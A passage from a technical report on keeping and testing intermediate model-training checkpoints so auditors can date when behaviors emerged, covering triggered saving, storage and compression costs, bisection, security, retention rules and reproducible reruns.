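Developers can also use a signal with a long and consistent lead to decide where to save checkpoints. In Howe's runs, induction appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the earlier head's score crossed its threshold. If the score crossed at step 5,000, the developer would save every 50 steps from step 5,550 to step 6,800, which takes 25 checkpoints. Howe fixed the range of 1.11 to 1.36 in advance and tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate, and induction appeared within it in all five.

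False alarms are less harmful here than in a warning system, because each one only wastes some storage, but they can be frequent. Howe built a second artificial language in which the earlier head was useful for another reason, then trained ten models that could not learn induction. The head's score triggered a false alarm in all ten. Also requiring the model's output to improve slightly at the same time removed these alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that learned induction.

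Most other recent signals come from research on grokking, in which a small model memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts answering new ones correctly. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) applies the updates from two batches in one order, then in the other, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. This distance, scaled by the size of the updates, rose before the model generalized in every run where Xu could date both events.

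Xu's signal often rises too early to be a useful trigger. In the slowest runs, it rose with 90% to 97% of the time to generalization still remaining, so a developer who began saving densely at that point would save densely for nearly the whole run-up to generalization. Measuring the signal also takes a fair amount of computation. Each measurement takes four forward and backward passes through the model, and Xu repeats it five times, for a total of 20 passes, while an ordinary training step takes one. With test batches as large as the training batches, measuring every 100 steps would add about 20% to the computation, and measuring every 500 steps would add about 4%.

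Other signals react later. *ILDR* (2026) reports that the overall size of the weights usually shifts at or after the transition, and that measures of the structure of the weight matrices give little warning. Both signals might still work with a buffer if they react within the buffer's length. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) is closer to what a developer would need, because it tries to flag the period around a transition and reports how the threshold affects false alarms and warning time. It tested this on transformers learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

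There is little evidence from larger-scale or more realistic training. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) changed the training of an image model partway through and looked for a signal that would separate the altered runs from a healthy one. After 25 batches of one alteration, the signal had clearly diverged, while the difference in loss was still within the normal variation between batches. But the paper used only one run for each condition and chose the thresholds for measuring the warning time after the results were known.

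These studies use their signals to detect or forecast a change, but they do not establish how well the signals would choose checkpoints for an audit. *LayerCheck* (Sun, 2026) describes software that does choose what to save, but its purpose is to recover from crashes in post-training. The software saves a layer of the model only when that layer's weights have changed by more than a threshold, which reduced total checkpoint size by up to 22.6 times.

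LayerCheck's files would be risky evidence of when a behavior began. The software restores a model by combining the latest saved copy of each layer, and those copies can come from different steps, so the restored model may never have existed during training. If it shows a behavior, the auditor can't be sure that the real model showed it at any of those steps. A trigger meant for auditing should save the whole model at once.

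### When the signal stays flat

Triggered saving fails if a behavior appears without changing the signal. The software then deletes the buffered checkpoints as usual, leaving only those from the regular schedule.

A trigger based on the loss is likely to miss a transition that affects few tokens. Suppose a new ability affects one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 units. The average loss falls by 0.0003, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between batches. The identification dip, which did not show in the model's average loss, is a real example.

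Grouping examples whose errors fall at the same time can reveal some of these hidden changes, but not all. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. The grouping separated the skills for different digit positions but missed carrying. They found carrying only after also splitting each example's error by the direction in which the weights had moved.

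Their method can't be used as a live trigger in this form, because it computes the important directions from checkpoints saved throughout the run. It could help an auditor find a hidden change afterwards, if the regular schedule saved enough checkpoints around it.

Developers can get a more sensitive trigger by testing specific abilities, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends for finding transitions that don't show up in the average loss. With a permanent checkpoint every 1,000 steps and 19 temporary ones in between, the developer could run short tests on each new permanent checkpoint. If any score differed clearly from its value at the previous permanent checkpoint, the software would keep the 19 temporary checkpoints permanently. Otherwise it would delete them. The temporary checkpoints have to be kept until the tests finish, so slow tests mean storing them for longer.

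This still covers only behaviors the tests can detect. It would also miss a brief episode that began and ended between two permanent checkpoints. If a person notices a problem three days later, the buffer has to reach back at least three days to be useful.

A trigger also has to be very reliable before it makes much difference to the average bracket. If it catches a share *q* of onsets, then

average bracket = *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *D*

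With *d* = 50 and *D* = 1,000, a trigger that catches half of all onsets reduces the average gap from 1,000 steps to 525. To get it below 100 steps, the trigger would have to catch about 95%. A developer cannot measure *q*, the share of onsets caught, in advance for unforeseen behaviors, so an auditor can count only on dating an onset to within the regular gap *D*.

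## What does it cost to keep and test the checkpoints, and does any rule require it?

Keeping every checkpoint usually costs a small fraction of what the training run cost. For a model with a trillion parameters and 232 checkpoints, the weights take up about 460 terabytes, which costs roughly $104,000 a year in standard cloud storage or $6,200 in archival storage. Testing can cost more than storage when each test involves thousands of long tasks. The retention rules in the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 cover documents about a model and don't mention its intermediate checkpoints.

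### How much space checkpoints take

The storage formula is a single multiplication:

storage = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × number of checkpoints

A parameter is one of the model's weights. It takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format, but the full training state takes roughly 12 to 16 bytes per parameter. With Adam, the optimizer that Biderman and colleagues used for Pythia, software typically keeps a 4-byte copy of each weight and two 4-byte running averages, for a total of 12 bytes. Some software also saves the 2-byte weight and its latest 2-byte gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment computed from the last batch), which brings the total to 16 bytes.

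The full state is therefore six to eight times as large as the 16-bit weights. The PyTorch guide's lower figure of two to three times fits models that store each weight in 4 bytes.

| Model | Checkpoints | Weights only | Full training state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 154 | 3.7 TB | 22 to 30 TB |
| BLOOM-176B, if saved every 1,000 steps | 93 | 33 TB | 196 to 262 TB |
| K2-65B, main stage | 360 | 47 TB | 281 to 374 TB |
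| One-trillion-parameter model | 232 | 464 TB | 2,800 to 3,700 TB |

The weights of all 16 models in the original Pythia suite total only about 15 TB. The BLOOM row is hypothetical and follows a calculation in *ULPack*, where Srinivasan Ashok (2026) argues that storage cost limits how finely researchers can follow a training run. The last row uses the mixed schedule with 5% spacing and a maximum gap of 1,000 steps.

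A developer could also keep the weights at all 232 checkpoints and the full state at only every tenth, which would take about 690 to 790 TB for the trillion-parameter model.

### What a year of storage costs

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists rates per hour that vary by location. At one of its regional rates, a terabyte costs about $224 a year in standard storage and $13 in archive storage, which is meant for files that people rarely open. The table applies those rates to the weights:

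| Model | Standard, per year | Archive, per year | Rough training cost | Standard as a share | Archive as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | $830 | $50 | $30,000 | 2.8% | 0.17% |
| K2-65B | $10,500 | $630 | $760,000 | 1.4% | 0.08% |
| One trillion parameters | $104,000 | $6,200 | $83 million | 0.12% | 0.007% |

The training costs are estimates of computation only and exclude salaries and failed runs. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The estimates assume a processor that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, which gives 7.2 × 10^17 operations per dollar. They also assume that the trillion-parameter model trains on 10 trillion tokens. Pythia and K2-65B trained on older, slower processors, so their training probably cost more than estimated, and checkpoint costs were probably a smaller share of it.

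Storage cost as a share of training cost decreases down the table because the models train on more tokens between checkpoints. Pythia has a checkpoint for every 2 billion tokens, and the trillion-parameter example has one for every 43 billion. Model size alone doesn't change the share in a model that uses all its parameters for every token, because doubling the parameters doubles both costs.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes training cheaper but doesn't shrink the checkpoints. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would cost about $4.2 million. Storing its checkpoints would cost 2.5% of that each year in standard storage and 0.15% in archive storage.

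Saving the full training state at every checkpoint would raise the trillion-parameter model's annual bill to between $620,000 and $830,000 in standard storage, or between $37,000 and $50,000 in an archive. Denser saving during reinforcement learning (RL) adds much less. Saving the weights every 20 steps of a 1,375-step RL run would produce 68 intermediate checkpoints, which would cost $30,000 a year to keep in standard storage or $1,800 a year in an archive.

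At these costs, lack of space seems a weak reason for a well-funded developer to delete checkpoints, but it can still matter to an open project. Liu and colleagues held back 240 K2-65B checkpoints for lack of space. Those checkpoints total about 31 TB, which would cost about $7,000 a year to store at the standard rate.

Archive storage has charges that an auditor should plan for:

- Reading a file costs $0.05 per gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). Reading all 464 TB once would cost about $21,600, more than three years of archive storage. Reading eight checkpoints would cost about $750.
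- Sending data out over the internet costs extra. Downloading the whole series would add about $39,000 for most destinations. Google Cloud doesn't charge for moving data to its own computers in the same location, so it is much cheaper to run the tests there.
- Google Cloud bills each archived file for at least 365 days, even if the customer deletes it sooner.

Archive storage is a poor place for a rolling buffer of temporary checkpoints because it has a minimum charge. Standard storage has no minimum, and keeping a buffer of 20 sets of the trillion-parameter model's weights in it would cost about $750 a month.

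### Storing only the differences

Neighboring checkpoints have similar weights, so a developer can store one complete checkpoint and then only the changes. If the compression is lossless, the rebuilt checkpoints are identical to the originals.

A common method compares the two copies of each weight bit by bit and records where they differ. Long runs of matching bits compress well, but two nearly equal numbers can have very different bits, just as 999 and 1,000 share no digits. Srinivasan Ashok gives an example of two neighboring 16-bit values that differ in 11 bits.

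ULPack, his compression program, avoids the problem in three steps:

1. It converts each weight to its position in an ordered list of all the numbers the format can represent.
2. It subtracts the old position from the new one. A small change in the weight now always gives a small number.
3. It uses the old weight's exponent, the part of the number that gives its rough size, to predict how many bits the difference will need. Predictable values take less space.

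The prediction needs no extra data, because anyone rebuilding the new checkpoint already has the old one. These are the sizes that Srinivasan Ashok reports, as a share of the uncompressed weights:

| Model and stage | Gap between checkpoints | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B, last 3% of training | 1,000 steps | 33% |
| Amber, one pair | one checkpoint interval | 42% |
| BLOOM-176B, across training | 5,000 steps | 53% |
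| BLOOM-176B, across training | 10,000 steps | 57% |
| Pythia-70M, one late pair | 1,000 steps | 60% |
| MultiBERTs, steps 80,000 to 100,000 | 20,000 steps | 79% |

*Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports a similar result for Amber with the bit-by-bit method. With the exponents compressed separately from the remaining digits, the total size fell as low as 38% in later checkpoints.

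The BLOOM figure of 33% is a favorable case, since weights change less near the end of training. With a fixed gap of 10,000 steps, the compressed size fell from 67% early in BLOOM's run to 46% late in it. The BLOOM and Amber results also come from only one portion of each model's weights. An audit schedule puts many checkpoints early in training, where the weights change faster but the gaps are shorter. These tests don't cover that combination or the optimizer's state.

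Extra checkpoints add considerable storage even when compressed. Reducing the gap from 10,000 steps to 5,000 doubles the number of files but makes each one only about 8% smaller, so the total size rises by about 85%. Much of the compressed output is the last few digits of each difference between checkpoints, which are close to random. These digits made up 24% of the output for late BLOOM checkpoints and 82% for MultiBERTs, whose 32-bit weights have more of them.

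Checkpoints can be compressed much more when they are only a few steps apart. *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking GPT-2 Medium checkpoints more than eightfold over the 10 steps after a complete copy. That could help with storing a dense buffer of checkpoints around a suspected transition, but it doesn't show how well checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would compress.

Storing differences also makes individual checkpoints harder to open. To rebuild the fiftieth checkpoint in an unbroken chain, the software has to decode all the files before it, and one damaged file makes every later checkpoint unrecoverable. A developer can limit both problems by storing a complete copy at every twentieth checkpoint. At Amber's ratio of 42%, the trillion-parameter series would then shrink from 464 TB to about 209 TB.

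Opening a checkpoint could still take hours. Waddington and Constantinescu's *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) reports a decompression speed of 3.76 gibibytes per second on 16 processor cores. At that speed, decoding each set of trillion-parameter weights takes about 8 minutes, and decoding a checkpoint at the end of a chain of 19 differences takes about 2.6 hours. More cores would shorten this.

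The saving is about $57,000 a year in standard storage but only $3,400 a year in an archive, where plain copies are probably the better choice because the saving doesn't justify the trouble.

### How much loss an auditor can tolerate

Lossy compression makes files smaller by discarding some detail in the weights. Kim and Belyaev (2025), in *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints*, combine it with predictions from the previous checkpoint and report that the model still performs well. Good average performance isn't quite enough for an auditor, though, because dating a transition depends on one behavior's score near one threshold.

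Suppose compression lowers every score by one percentage point. If accuracy is rising by 5 points every 1,000 steps, the behavior appears to start 200 steps later, which is minor when checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If accuracy is rising by only 0.1 points every 1,000 steps, the same error delays the apparent start by 10,000 steps. For a behavior that jumps from 0% to 60% within a few steps, the estimated date would barely change.

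Tests that depend on a single most likely token are more fragile. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and turn a fail into a pass.

A developer can check the error that compression causes for a known behavior by testing a few checkpoints before and after compression. Developers can't do this for behaviors nobody has thought of yet, which are the main reason to keep checkpoints, so the permanent copies should be lossless. Saving 16-bit weights without the more precise copy in the training state is acceptable for dating if the developer normally runs the model in 16 bits.

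### What testing costs

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. This gives a simple way to compare a test with the run it examines:

cost of testing one checkpoint ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens in the test

A test with 2,500 questions of 1,000 tokens each, including the answers, has 2.5 million tokens. Running it on one checkpoint takes less than half the computation of one Pythia training step. Running it on all 154 checkpoints takes about as much computation as 61 steps, or 0.04% of the training run. Models write answers one token at a time, which uses processors less efficiently than training does. Even if that makes each token take ten times as much processor time, testing all the checkpoints would cost 0.4% as much as training, or about $130 for Pythia-12B.

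Long tasks cost more to test. An auditor needs about 3,000 attempts per checkpoint for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, testing one checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model costs about $830 if the tests run as efficiently as training, and $8,300 if they run a tenth as efficiently. Most pretraining checkpoints can't do such tasks, so these tests mainly apply to post-training. For an RL run with 70 checkpoints, including the first and last, testing would cost $58,000 to $580,000 in total. Storing the same checkpoints in an archive costs less than $2,000 a year.

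Staff time may be the larger expense for a simple test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analyzing most evaluations of serious risks. Most of that work happens once, however many checkpoints the auditor tests.

### Bisection

Bisection, the search by halving that Baherwani and colleagues used, keeps the number of tests low. Each test halves the number of remaining gaps:

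number of tests = log₂(number of checkpoints − 1), rounded up

The 154 checkpoints have 153 gaps between them. Seven tests can separate at most 128 gaps and eight can separate 256, so the search takes at most eight tests. The 232-checkpoint schedule also takes eight, and K2-65B's 360 checkpoints would take nine. For the RL run with 70 checkpoints, running seven tests instead of 70 would cut the cost to between $5,800 and $58,000.

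The saving depends on the behavior persisting once it appears. Suppose it is present from checkpoint 30 to checkpoint 60, disappears, and returns permanently at checkpoint 120. The auditor tests checkpoint 77 first, finds nothing, and discards the earlier half. The remaining tests, at checkpoints 115, 134, 124, 119, 121 and 120, all give correct results, but the auditor reports an onset between checkpoints 119 and 120, about 90 checkpoints too late.

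If the behavior had never returned, the auditor would have had no reason to search, because the first and last checkpoints would both have lacked it.

A coarse scan followed by bisection is a reasonable compromise. The table compares the options for 154 checkpoints, with a test that makes no mistakes:

| Method | Tests | Chance of noticing a behavior present at only five neighboring checkpoints |
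|---|---|---|
| Test every checkpoint | 154 | 100% |
| Test every tenth, then bisect within the bracket | about 21 | about 50% |
| Bisect only | 8 | low, and dependent on where it falls |

An auditor should run cheap tests on every checkpoint. Bisection makes sense for expensive tests, ideally after a cheaper version of the same test has shown no sign that the behavior comes and goes.

A wrong test result can send the search into the wrong half. To reduce this risk, the auditor can run each test three times with new questions and take the majority result. If a single test is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. This raises the chance that all eight decisions are right from 66% to 94%, but the search takes 24 tests instead of eight.

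Bisection can take longer than testing every checkpoint, even though it needs fewer tests. The auditor has to finish each test before choosing the next checkpoint, so if each test takes a day, the search can take up to eight days. With enough processors, all 154 tests could run on the same day.

### Pauses and security

Training may have to stop while the software copies the weights. If the storage system accepts 100 gigabytes per second, writing the trillion-parameter model's weights takes 20 seconds, and writing 232 checkpoints takes about 77 minutes, or 0.06% of a 90-day run. Writing the full training state instead takes two to three minutes per checkpoint.

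Frequent saving slows training more in RL. If each step takes a minute and the developer saves the weights every 20 steps, the pauses add about 1.7% to the length of the run. Software can avoid most of this delay by copying the weights to spare memory and writing them to storage while training continues. Saving checkpoints for study also adds less time if the developer already saves them for crash recovery, since keeping a file instead of deleting it requires no pause.

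Security may be a stronger objection to keeping checkpoints than storage cost. Someone who steals a checkpoint from the last 1% of pretraining gets nearly everything the developer paid for in that stage. A checkpoint from before safety training can also be more dangerous than the released model, because it may not refuse harmful requests.

The European Commission's code sets out protections for unreleased weights that would apply naturally to stored checkpoints. Developers who sign it commit to:

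- keep an internal registry of every device and location that holds model weights;
- control access to those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged one;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security where encryption is appropriate;
- decrypt them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that doesn't retain data;
- restrict physical access to data centers.

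The work of securing checkpoints doesn't grow in proportion to their number. A single well-protected archive of 232 checkpoints has about as many points of entry to secure as one of 10, though a break-in would expose more checkpoints. The risk grows faster when the developer sends copies to other sites or gives more people access. An auditor can limit this risk by testing the checkpoints on the developer's own systems, which also avoids download charges.

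A developer that both compresses and encrypts checkpoints has to compress them first. Well-encrypted data looks random, so compression can no longer use the similarities between neighboring checkpoints.

An auditor also has to know that nobody has replaced a stored file. When saving a checkpoint, the developer can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, and give it to an outside party. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of 232 checkpoints takes less than 8 kilobytes, and the hashes reveal nothing useful about the weights. With them, the auditor can detect a later substitution but can't confirm that the developer saved the right model originally. If the developer uses lossy compression, the rebuilt files won't match the hashes of the originals.

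### Does any rule require developers to keep checkpoints?

The main retention duties in the EU and California are about documents:

| Rule | What developers must keep | For how long | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Measure 10.1 | descriptions of the model's architecture, integration into other systems, evaluations and safety measures | at least 10 years after the model goes on the market | not mentioned |
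| EU code of practice, Measure 9.4 | documentation of information gathered about serious incidents | at least 5 years | not mentioned |
| California SB 53, section 22757.12(f) | the unredacted information behind redactions in published documents | 5 years | not mentioned |

#### The EU

The EU code is voluntary and offers developers one way to comply with the AI Act. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, ties the documentation duties to Article 53(1) of the Act and to Annexes XI and XII. Annex XI asks for a description of the training process. A developer could describe its checkpoint schedule there, but no one could test the model at step 65,000 from that description alone.

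The code calls for some testing before a model is finished. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, has developers run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. These evaluations could roughly date a change in behavior if they tested for it, but the developer could still delete each checkpoint afterward. The code requires full evaluations to be reproducible, which might imply keeping the model, but it exempts the lighter ones from that standard.

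Other parts of the code are more closely related to the reason for keeping checkpoints. After a serious incident, developers must report a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the factors behind them. The initial report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but can omit this analysis. The final report must include it and is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. That is enough time for most bisections if the developer has kept the checkpoints.

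According to one of the code's recitals, the introductory statements that explain its aims, information about what led to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of the incident, so developers need to track relevant information beforehand. This reasoning applies well to checkpoints, but the measures that follow require developers to keep records and do not mention weights.

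These rules also don't cover the projects that publish their checkpoints. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose such a risk. At an estimated 6 operations per parameter per token, Pythia-12B took about 2 × 10^22 operations and K2-65B about 5 × 10^23. The trillion-parameter example would take 6 × 10^25.

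The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They include the power to request information and access to models. A request for access might cover a stored checkpoint, but a developer can't provide one it has deleted.

If the EU extended its 10-year retention period to the weights of intermediate checkpoints, the developer of the trillion-parameter model would pay about $62,000 in archive charges over the decade, less than 0.1% of the estimated training cost.

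#### California

According to AGORA's summary, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to assess catastrophic risks. The law also sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. None of these provisions requires developers to keep earlier versions of a model.

The law's retention clause covers only information redacted from published documents. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a developer that makes such redactions, for example to protect trade secrets, to keep the unredacted information for five years. If a developer redacted a description of its checkpoint schedule from its safety framework, the clause would require it to keep the description but not the checkpoints.

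#### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its section headings include transparency requirements, reporting, duties and obligations, and developer disclosure, but no heading refers to retaining records or models. One of those sections could still contain a retention duty, so an auditor should read their full text before concluding that the law has none.

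MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law drops the third-party audits in earlier drafts but keeps a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours. An eight-day bisection could not finish in that time, so a first report would normally go in before anyone had dated the behavior.

New York may be able to add a requirement later without passing another law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Whether that authority covers keeping model weights depends on the act's wording.

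## Can missing checkpoints be recreated by rerunning training?

An auditor can restart training from a saved state and save checkpoints more often. With suites such as Pythia and OLMo, this produces checkpoints that closely resemble the missing ones. They can date a transition in a similar run, but not in the original. To recreate the original weights exactly, the developer has to make training repeatable to the last bit before the run begins. The company Gensyn did this in 2026 for a pretraining run of 400 billion tokens, at about a fifth of normal speed.

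### Rerunning only the bracket

The method replaces dense storage with a few full training states and a record of the data order:

1. During the original run, the developer saves the weights every 1,000 steps and the full training state less often, perhaps every 10,000 steps.
2. The auditor tests the saved weights and finds the bracket, say steps 65,000 to 66,000.
3. The auditor loads the last full state from before the bracket and resumes training on the same text in the same order. From step 65,000 onward, the software saves every 50 steps.
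4. At step 66,000, the auditor compares the rerun with the original checkpoint.
5. If they match, the auditor tests the new checkpoints and narrows the bracket to 50 steps. Bisection takes at most five tests.

If the new checkpoints contain the full training state, the auditor can then rerun the 50-step interval and save at every step. That would narrow the onset to a single batch of text.

Rerunning one 1,000-step gap takes 0.7% of Pythia's 143,000 steps, provided a full state was saved at the start of the gap. If full states were saved only every 10,000 steps, the rerun in this example would have to start at step 60,000 and would take 4.2% of the original run. The average rerun across all gaps would be 5,500 steps, or 3.8%.

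Dense storage can be cheaper than a single rerun. The next table uses the same prices as the storage estimates above and assumes 143,000 steps. It compares rerunning one gap with archiving the weights every 50 steps for the whole run:

| Model | Rerun of one 1,000-step gap | Archive of weights every 50 steps, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | $210 | $920 |
| One trillion parameters, all used for every token | $580,000 | $76,000 |
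| One trillion parameters, 50 billion used per token | $29,000 | $76,000 |

For the second model, one rerun costs as much as seven years of dense archiving. A developer who expects to date even one behavior in such a model should save the weights more often. The software would have to write them in the background, because pausing for 20 seconds at each of 2,860 checkpoints would add 0.7% to a 90-day run, as much as the rerun would.

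Reruns also need a lot of hardware at short notice. A thousand steps of that 90-day run take about 15 hours on the original cluster and six days on a tenth of it.

### Why reruns diverge

A rerun can start from the same weights and use the same text as the original run but still end with different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a common 4-byte number format. The sum (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the small number in the first addition, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

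Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a large sum among many units. Fast software often adds the partial results in whatever order the units finish. That order can vary between two runs on the same machine, which can change how the total is rounded. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, this variation occurs mainly in the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates how to adjust the weights. The rounding differences are tiny at first, but every later step starts from the altered weights.

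Moving to other hardware adds further differences. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, list several:

- Some chips calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two.
- Some chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero.
- The same seed gives different random numbers on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and an ordinary processor.
- A different number of GPUs regroups the sums. With ordinary data-loading software, it also changes the order of the batches.

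Software updates can also change the result of a rerun. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, which uses only operations that give the same result each time and stops with an error if none is available. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform.

The most avoidable cause of a rerun diverging from the original is a checkpoint that lacks part of the training state. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also save the optimizer's step counters and the position in the learning-rate schedule. They warn that an incomplete state can change the course of training even when the weights look plausible.

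### How close past reruns came

Some reruns don't need to be exact. In the pronoun experiment, Biderman and colleagues tested the effect of different text by resuming training of four sizes of Pythia model from about 10,000 steps before the end, and one of them also from about 30,000. They then compared the altered models with the originals. On one test, the 6.9-billion-weight model moved from favoring gender stereotypes to favoring their opposites, a change that rounding is unlikely to explain. An auditor looking for a subtler effect should also rerun the segment with the original text, to measure how much rerunning alone changes the model.

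Ai2 reran the start of OLMo 2 1B's training from the official step 0 weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The rerun covers 37,000 steps, about 2% of the official run's main stage. Ai2 warns that the new checkpoints "aren't identical to the original run" because training environments are not deterministic, and that performance may differ slightly.

The onsets that Reblitz-Richardson measured, at steps 4,000 and 7,000, therefore apply to the rerun. For the official model, if the checkpoint at step 10,000 passes the same test, an auditor could only place the onset between that checkpoint and the one at step 0.

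Dahiya and Blondin's dense Pythia-160M run is a less exact copy because it used a new seed. Its loss differed from the released model's by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. This is good evidence that the two models were learning ordinary text at a similar rate by then.

A close match in loss between the original run and a rerun is much weaker evidence that a particular behavior arrived at the same step in both. The identification dip doesn't show up in the loss, so two runs could have nearly equal losses but reach the bottom of the dip hundreds of steps apart.

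Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tried to reproduce the training of Pythia-160M much more closely. They trained two copies for the full 143,000 steps with the original initial weights, data order and nominal settings. They used 8 GPUs instead of the original 32, which changed the order in which numbers were added. One copy used version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's training software, and the other used a modern version.

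The copies differed from the original more than the researchers expected. The researchers compared the models on subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's preference, such as a fondness for dogs, by training on number sequences the other generated. This effect grew sharply during pretraining in the original but much less in the copy made with modern software.

Tang and colleagues later found that the two software versions lower the learning rate differently. Version 1.0 reaches the minimum at about step 115,000 and stays there, while the modern version reaches it only at the end. As a result, the learning rate summed over the run was about 6% higher in the modern version, although the nominal settings were the same. They noticed the difference in weights that correspond to no real token, because training text doesn't affect these weights and they shrink at a rate that depends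 on the learning rate.

The copy made with version 1.0 followed the original's course more closely, but preferences passed between it and the original only about as well as between models with the same initial weights and different data orders. By this measure, keeping the data order the same made little difference after a full run. However, subliminal learning is an unusual measure and may be more sensitive than the tests an auditor would use. These copies also had 143,000 steps to diverge, far more than a rerun of the gap between two checkpoints would have.

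The same researchers found an accidental test of a wrong optimizer state. Three released PolyPythia models, supposedly trained from different initial weights, had exactly the original Pythia-160M weights at step 1. The software probably calculated the first gradient on one set of weights, then replaced the weights but kept that gradient in the optimizer's running averages. By the end of training, these models' weights were as far from the original's as those of models trained on different data orders. The wrong gradient was present from the start, though numerical differences may have contributed to the divergence.

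A rerun may also miss an event altogether. LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2* (2024) reports that the first severe spike in K2-65B did not return when the team restarted from checkpoint 160. An auditor who had only the second attempt would not have seen that spike. LLM360 doesn't say whether it changed the data or settings for the restart, so we can't attribute the difference to rounding alone.

### Testing a rerun against shared checkpoints

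An exact replay goes through the same weights as the original run, so its checkpoints are identical to the missing ones. If a behavior appears between steps 65,300 and 65,350 of an exact replay, the auditor can report that bracket for the original. A near copy gives only an estimate, so the auditor can still certify only that the behavior appeared between steps 65,000 and 66,000 of the original.

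To check whether a rerun is an exact replay, the auditor compares the cryptographic hash of its weights with that of an original checkpoint from later in training. A match at step 66,000 is strong evidence that the rerun reproduced the previous 1,000 steps exactly, because any earlier difference would have had to cancel out perfectly.

The hash of a near copy will not match the original's, so the auditor has to judge how close the copy is. Comparing losses is easiest but least informative. Comparing scores on the behavior itself, question by question, is better, as is checking whether the copy's weights are much closer to the original's than those of a run with a different seed.

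Even if the rerun matches the original at the checkpoints on both sides of a gap, the behavior may have appeared at a different step in each run. For example, if it appeared at step 65,900 in the original and at step 65,100 in the rerun, both models would lack it at step 65,000 and have it at step 66,000. Similarly, the shared OLMo 2 1B checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 can't confirm the onsets measured in the rerun, because they all come after those onsets.

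Repeating the rerun several times from the same full state would help show how much rounding moves the date. Five reruns of a 1,000-step Pythia gap would take 3.5% of the original computation. If all five onsets fell within 60 steps of each other, rounding probably has little effect, and the original onset was probably close by. If they were scattered across the gap, the reruns would barely narrow the original bracket. Repetition can't reveal an error that all five reruns share, such as one caused by the changed learning-rate schedule in the newer GPT-NeoX.

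### Bit-exact training

Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can reproduce any training step exactly. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order and uses the same rounding rules on every type of chip. Random numbers depend only on the seed and a position in a list, and the order of the training text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. To replay a step on one device, the software does each original GPU's share of the work in turn and combines the results in the same order as the cluster did.

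The team released a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. For most of the run, checkpoints are about 0.5 billion tokens apart, which is closer than Pythia's later checkpoints, and an auditor can rerun the training between two of them to find the single step at which a behavior appears. The run stopped and restarted several times, and the team used the hashes to check that repeated steps matched the earlier attempt.

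At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on an eight-GPU machine, one of those GPUs would take roughly 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about a day to replay a 100-step gap. Replaying the whole run would take more than two years, so they propose that many independent auditors check different steps.

Making the original training exactly replayable made it much slower. On the same cluster, ordinary PyTorch processed text 5.2 times as fast, or 6.7 times as fast when the replayable run also calculated a hash at every step, which took about 6 seconds each time. The slowdown would have been greater if the team had not also switched to 8-bit arithmetic for speed. The final loss was about 0.2 higher than in a comparison run with 16-bit arithmetic.

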